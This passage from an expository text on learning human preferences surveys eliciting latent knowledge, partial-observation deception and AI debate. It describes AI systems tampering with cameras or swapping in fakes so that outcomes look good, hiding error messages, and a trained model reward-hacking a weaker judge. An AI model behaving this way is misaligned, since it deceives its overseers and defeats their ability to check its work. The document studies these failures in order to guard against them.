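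When a rule and a judgment about a case conflict, the judgment may be the mistake. An owner who wants to keep newspapers for a week may tell the robot to throw out a three-day-old one because it looks crumpled in the picture, and would be glad to be reminded of the rule. Judgments about cases can also be less stable than principles, as the boxcar experiments suggested. If a designer always let the case override the rule, the order in which people saw the cases would affect the learned rule.

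The three approaches demand different things from the person.

| Ask for | What the person has to do | What a good answer provides | What can easily go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case | Judge one object or situation | A label, but little about how far it extends | The case is unreadable, or the person has no view |
| The rule | Foresee what the rule would do | Guidance on many cases | The person overlooks an exception |
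| Both | Judge a rule and some of its consequences | A check on whether the two agree | It takes longer, and one answer may influence the other |

For most purposes, it seems best to ask people both to choose a rule and to check cases. The robot could ask the owner to choose between a few rules, then describe what the chosen one would do: "I'd take the wrapper from the table, leave the ring, and throw away the sculpture. Is that right?" That way, the owner doesn't have to think of the exceptions. The description should include cases on which the chosen rule differs from the most similar rules, since agreement about a wrapper on the floor, which they all treat the same way, wouldn't show which rule the owner meant. The robot should also include a few real objects at random, in case the owner's rule isn't one it has considered.

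If the owner objects to losing the sculpture, the robot needs to ask why instead of just adding an exception for it. The owner may want to keep everything a friend has made, may not consider the sculpture rubbish, or may decide on reflection that the rule was right. These possibilities have different consequences for the next object.

The order of the questions also matters, because an owner who has just endorsed "remove rubbish" may give up the sculpture to be consistent. Asking about cases, with reasons, before proposing a rule reduces this pressure, though the choice of cases could influence which rule the owner accepts. A designer with many users can try both orders and see whether the final rules differ.

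Showing consequences helps only if the person can recognize a bad one. An owner who doesn't know that the robot crushes used batteries will approve both the rule and the case.

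## Questions about outcomes people cannot understand

The robot could fix the battery problem by telling the owner about the crushing and the risk of fire. The owner understands fires and would withdraw the approval at once. A more capable system may bring about outcomes that nobody can explain so briefly. A person asked about such an outcome can see the question clearly, hold a firm view and repeat it every time without understanding what the question describes.

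*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's locks and machinery, which are too complicated for the diamond's owner. A predictor calculates what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, the owner judges the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others replace it with a convincing fake or make the camera keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one.

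To predict the video correctly in such cases, the predictor has to represent the swap or tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They want to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions about it, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answered honestly, the owner could reject bad plans without understanding how they worked.

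### Why every separating query favours the wrong rule

The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, in which the owner can tell what happened and label the answer. If the predictor's model of the world is accurate, at least two rules fit all of those labels. The "direct translator" finds the diamond in the predictor's model and reports its location in the owner's terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe.

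| What happens | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator | Owner's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | no | no | no |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | no | yes | yes |
| It is safe, but a faulty camera shows an empty pedestal | yes | no | no |

To separate these rules, a learner could ask the owner about the perfect fake. The human simulator predicts whatever the owner would say, so the direct translator disagrees with it only when the owner is wrong. If they disagree here, the owner answers "yes", as the simulator predicted, and the learner rejects the direct translator, which was the rule the owner wanted.

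The same thing happens on every query that separates the two rules, because they differ only where the owner is mistaken. A learner that adjusts probabilities instead of eliminating rules does no better. Each answer makes the human simulator more probable, just as wrong answers about grey smears made the intended rule less probable, so more queries make the error worse.

Random mistakes would do less damage, because they sometimes favour one rule and sometimes the other. Asking more people doesn't help if they would all believe the same video.

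An owner who abstains on every complicated case avoids the damage but leaves the two rules tied. Christiano and colleagues considered ways to break the tie with better labels. For example, a trusted person could tamper with the vault and label the result, since they know what they did. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 7, 12 and 90 would miss it, so a rule that simulates the observer gets this case wrong.

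But a rule that simulates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses answers correctly. It still fails if the system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows. Better labels therefore make the simulated observer more knowledgeable, but they don't show that the reporter describes what really happened.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed a related problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. A person chooses the better of two records of a system's behaviour, but each record shows only part of what the system did, so the person forms a belief about the rest. As in the plate-reaching example, the chance of choosing an option depends on the difference in reward, but here the rewards are those the person expects given their belief.

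A learner that ignores this distinction finds the behaviour that looks best to the person. Lang and colleagues proved that, if each situation always produces the same record, any such behaviour that differs from the best behaviour has at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the system makes people overestimate its performance more than they would under the best behaviour, as when a household robot sweeps crumbs under the rug. In "overjustification", it gives up some real performance to stop people from underestimating it, as when the robot stops to show its owner every crumb.

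Suppose instead that the learner knows exactly what the person believes on seeing each record. It can then avoid treating appearances as facts, but the answers may still not settle what the person wants. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. With invented numbers, two different reward functions could be:

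| What the assistant did | Person's belief on seeing the log | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed the software with errors visible | 90% | 6 | 5 |
| Installed the software with errors hidden | 10% | 4 | 13 |
| Expected reward | | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Both functions predict the same choice in any comparison that includes this log. If the person's values match function 1, no number of such comparisons will rule out function 2, which rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

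The general result uses two matrices. **B** contains the person's beliefs, with a row for each possible record and a column for each sequence of events that might lie behind it. **Γ** adds up the rewards of the individual situations in each sequence to give its total value. Unlimited comparisons determine these totals, up to a constant that makes no difference to which behaviour is best, exactly when

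ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}.

The left-hand side, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity, is the set of changes to the totals that average to zero under every belief (the kernel of **B**) and that some change in the rewards could produce (the image of **Γ**). The learner cannot detect any nonzero change in this set from the person's answers.

Partial observation doesn't always leave ambiguity. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, so the person can't tell it from a skipped one. The person's comparisons still determine the total rewards, because the only change to those totals that would average out can't come from adding up rewards for individual situations.

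Lang and colleagues tested four small settings with simulated people. A learner that ignored partial observation never found the best behaviour. A learner that knew the person's beliefs found it in three settings. In one of those three, the answers left some ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also proved that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But no one can yet come close to writing down everything a person believes about a complex situation.

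This also changes what the robot can learn from the owner's response about the battery. If the robot knows the owner pictures it carrying things to a bin, it should treat "remove it" as approval for carrying the battery to a bin, but not as evidence for or against crushing it.

### Translating between concepts

The direct translator has a harder job than its name suggests. Suppose the predictor stores what is at every position in space, while its owner thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "abroad". The translator can search the positions for the diamond and pick the matching description. This case is easy because both models include the diamond.

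A system may also divide up the world in ways that have no obvious counterpart in human thinking. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that represents everything as constantly changing physical fields. If asked whether this is the chair someone sat on a minute ago, the system should answer "yes", even though nothing in its model stays the same. It should answer "no" if somebody has replaced the chair with an identical one. A person who only sees the two chairs can't check whether the system has learned this distinction.

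Human concepts can also be wrong. People might believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while a system models viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, "miasma was present" seems a fair translation of what the system has modeled, because the word tracks whatever really causes such outbreaks. It is a bad translation if a poisoner targeted the guests. Christiano and colleagues regard the right answer in such cases as a philosophical question and set them aside, concentrating on questions with a clear answer that a person would recognize after learning what happened. The diamond case fits that description, but the bottle-top sculpture may not, because its owner may have had nothing to discover.

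Since labels can't separate the translator from the simulator, a learner might choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which favors the translator. But the translator's complexity grows with the distance between the two sets of concepts, while the simulator's doesn't. If the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to people in a room, the simulator may become the simpler rule.

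Another idea is to look for inconsistencies across cases. Tampering might be visible in one break-in and hidden in another that is nearly identical. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people could see it would look suspicious, even though people would accept each answer on its own. However, a reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent. Christiano and colleagues could imagine a counterexample to every method they considered. They expected significant progress by the end of 2022, but Lang and colleagues still called the problem unsolved in 2024.

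### Smaller questions and familiar consequences

One proposed remedy is to break a hard question into parts that people can judge. To find out whether a plan protects the diamond, a system could ask whether anyone entered the room, whether the video came from the camera, and whether the object on the pedestal still weighs the same. It could split each question again until a person could answer every part.

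This assumes that such parts exist and that somebody knows which ones matter. An attack that relies on unknown physics may consist entirely of steps that look harmless. Mistakes also accumulate across parts. If people judged each of 20 parts with 95% accuracy and their mistakes were independent, they would get every part right only 36% of the time.

Christiano and colleagues also object that, even if the method works, training a system that explains its knowledge may cost far more than training one that merely has it. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. If explanation is much more expensive, developers will be tempted to do without it.

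A designer can also ask about consequences people already understand. The owner doesn't need to know battery chemistry to answer "Would you accept a one in fifty chance of a fire?" This works well if the system predicts the fire and reports it honestly. In the diamond case, however, people already understand the question "Will it still be there tomorrow?", and the difficulty is getting a true answer.

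Christiano and colleagues think familiar questions might be enough if that difficulty can be overcome. A person would judge which of two possible versions of themselves tomorrow they trust more, perhaps because one has eaten and the other has missed a meal. Tomorrow's self would choose the next day's self in the same way, and so on, until a much later self, who has had time to learn, could judge the outcomes that today's person can't understand.

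The proposal assumes that a system can keep people safe while they learn, and that each version of a person is a reasonable judge of the next. Small errors could build up across these versions too. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already take the same risk when they make choices that affect who they will become.

### Debate between systems

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each system has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, and that the judge can recognize a good refutation.

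In 2022 experiments, short debates about long stories did not make people significantly more accurate. Later studies found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but much less consistently when the judge had the same information. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates about COVID-19 claims raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single system lowered it by 1.3%.

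Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably accept a false statement about US policy towards them.

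Each person chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words. In the "consultancy" condition, a single system answered the person's questions and argued for one statement, which was false half the time.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
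| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate alone and from both kinds of vote were statistically significant, but the improvement on related subtopics was not. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

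These results are encouraging, since people with false beliefs are the ones whose answers mislead a learner. But with about a hundred people per condition, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so an accuracy of 57.6% may be no better than the 50% expected by chance. Even if the true accuracy is 57.6%, a majority vote would need about 115 judges to be right 95% of the time, and more if the same misleading argument persuades many of them. The debate group also started with more wrong answers than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

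Language models did worse as judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold the false general belief. Among these, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, the largest correction among the commercial models, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. A learner that relied on either judge would still get mostly wrong answers, though the models may have been partly playing their assigned role.

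A judge's mistakes matter even more when a system trains on the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether each solution was correct. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval rose during training while the share of correct answers fell. The model was learning to produce what the judge would accept, much as the human simulator reports what people would believe.

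In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not fall afterwards. The peak was 72.6% without a critic, and a model trained on the known answers reached 77.3%.

The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won nearly every time. A limit of 150 words or less prevented this but left less room for careful explanations. The experiment used a model as the judge and problems with checkable answers, so it provides little evidence about whether a person could judge an outcome nobody understands.

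It is also unclear whether debate will keep working as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four ways for weaker systems to oversee stronger ones. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Tools and time

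A person might also judge better with more sensors, more time or an assistant. These help only if the necessary information exists in a form the person can use and the tools are reliable. More cameras would expose a clumsy theft from the vault. But Christiano and colleagues consider it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than a powerful system can find ways around them.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) describes a more ambitious proposal, in which AI assistants help people grade other systems and are themselves trained with help from people who have assistants. Early experiments were promising. Researchers often test assistance with "sandwiching", in which non-experts use a model to try to match experts. This shows whether a tool can close the gap between non-experts and experts, but it can't test questions that no expert can answer.

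A stronger assistant can also make its user less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed with consultants more often as the consultants became more capable. The judges' accuracy fell because the researchers had told the consultants to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Even with good assistance, the version space still contains a human simulator, but it simulates an assisted person instead of an unaided one. The assisted person makes fewer mistakes, so this rule is safer to learn by accident. But whenever the simulator and the direct translator differ, the person's answer still wrongly favours the simulator.

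### Values in unfamiliar situations

Sensors, debates and assistants can give people better information, but the computer scientist Wei Dai argued in 2018 that human values may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and adversarial images can make them fail badly. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. He suggested that they make sense only in a small region of possible situations and produce essentially random results outside it.

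In one of his examples, you discover that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. You have to decide whether you may switch it off, whether saving the game first makes a difference if you never intend to resume it, and whether it matters that an identical copy is running elsewhere. You could know every fact about the program and still have no reliable instinct about these questions. Leaving the game on isn't a safe default, because it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

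Outcomes people cannot understand are a serious problem for a learner that generates its own questions. Dai warned that a system trying to learn what people want could in effect be searching for situations in which their values lead them to judge wrongly. Disambiguation queries carry that risk because the learner looks for cases unlike the ones it has already seen.

Other researchers objected that people's instincts protect them from bad reasoning, for example when a grand theory of society seems to require mass killing. Dai replied that instincts, too, developed in a narrow range of situations, though he later suggested that instinct and reasoning could check each other. Another objection was that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Dai agreed that this helps, but pointed out that an argument can be extremely persuasive and still wrong.

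The deepest objection was that a person's values can't be mistaken if they are the standard of what is right for that person. Dai answered that it seems wrong to treat random reactions as someone's real values and then maximize them. This reply is convincing when a person's reactions contradict each other or change with the wording, but less so when someone reacts to a strange case consistently and still endorses the reaction after careful thought, because it is hard to say what else could show that the reaction was a mistake.

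### Whose answer it is

When an assistant helps a person answer a question, the result may be the answer the person would have given with better information, or it may be the assistant's answer repeated by the person. The battery example supports the first possibility, because the robot supplies a fact about fires and the owner applies a dislike of fires that they already had. Christiano and colleagues hope the same would be true of people's later selves, who would learn at their own pace while a system kept them safe.

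Dai was less hopeful, because an assistant can change people's values without anyone intending it. An assistant that explains a hard case has to choose what to mention, which comparisons to draw and when to stop. In an unfamiliar case, the person may not hold a firm enough view to resist the influence of those choices.

The accuracy measured under consultancy doesn't show whether people deferred to the system. The consultant defended the wrong statement half the time, so a person who always agreed with the consultant would be right 50% of the time, as would a person who ignored the consultant and guessed. The observed 48.8% is consistent with both.

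A better test would randomly assign people to assistants that argue for opposite answers. If 80% choose A after hearing the case for A and 80% choose B after hearing the case for B, most of the answers came from the assistants. Testing people later without help, on a related case that the assistant never mentioned, would show whether they had understood the explanation or only accepted its conclusion. Carro and colleagues included a test of this kind, the related-subtopic condition, but the small improvement they found could easily be due to chance.

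Substituting a model's answer for a person's matters less for questions of fact. If the diamond is gone, its owner has no reason to care who worked that out, as long as the source is reliable. In the COVID-19 experiment, model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. That is an advantage when the question is whether a claim is true. But when the question is what a particular owner wants done with a sculpture, no such fact supports a model's answer over the owner's.
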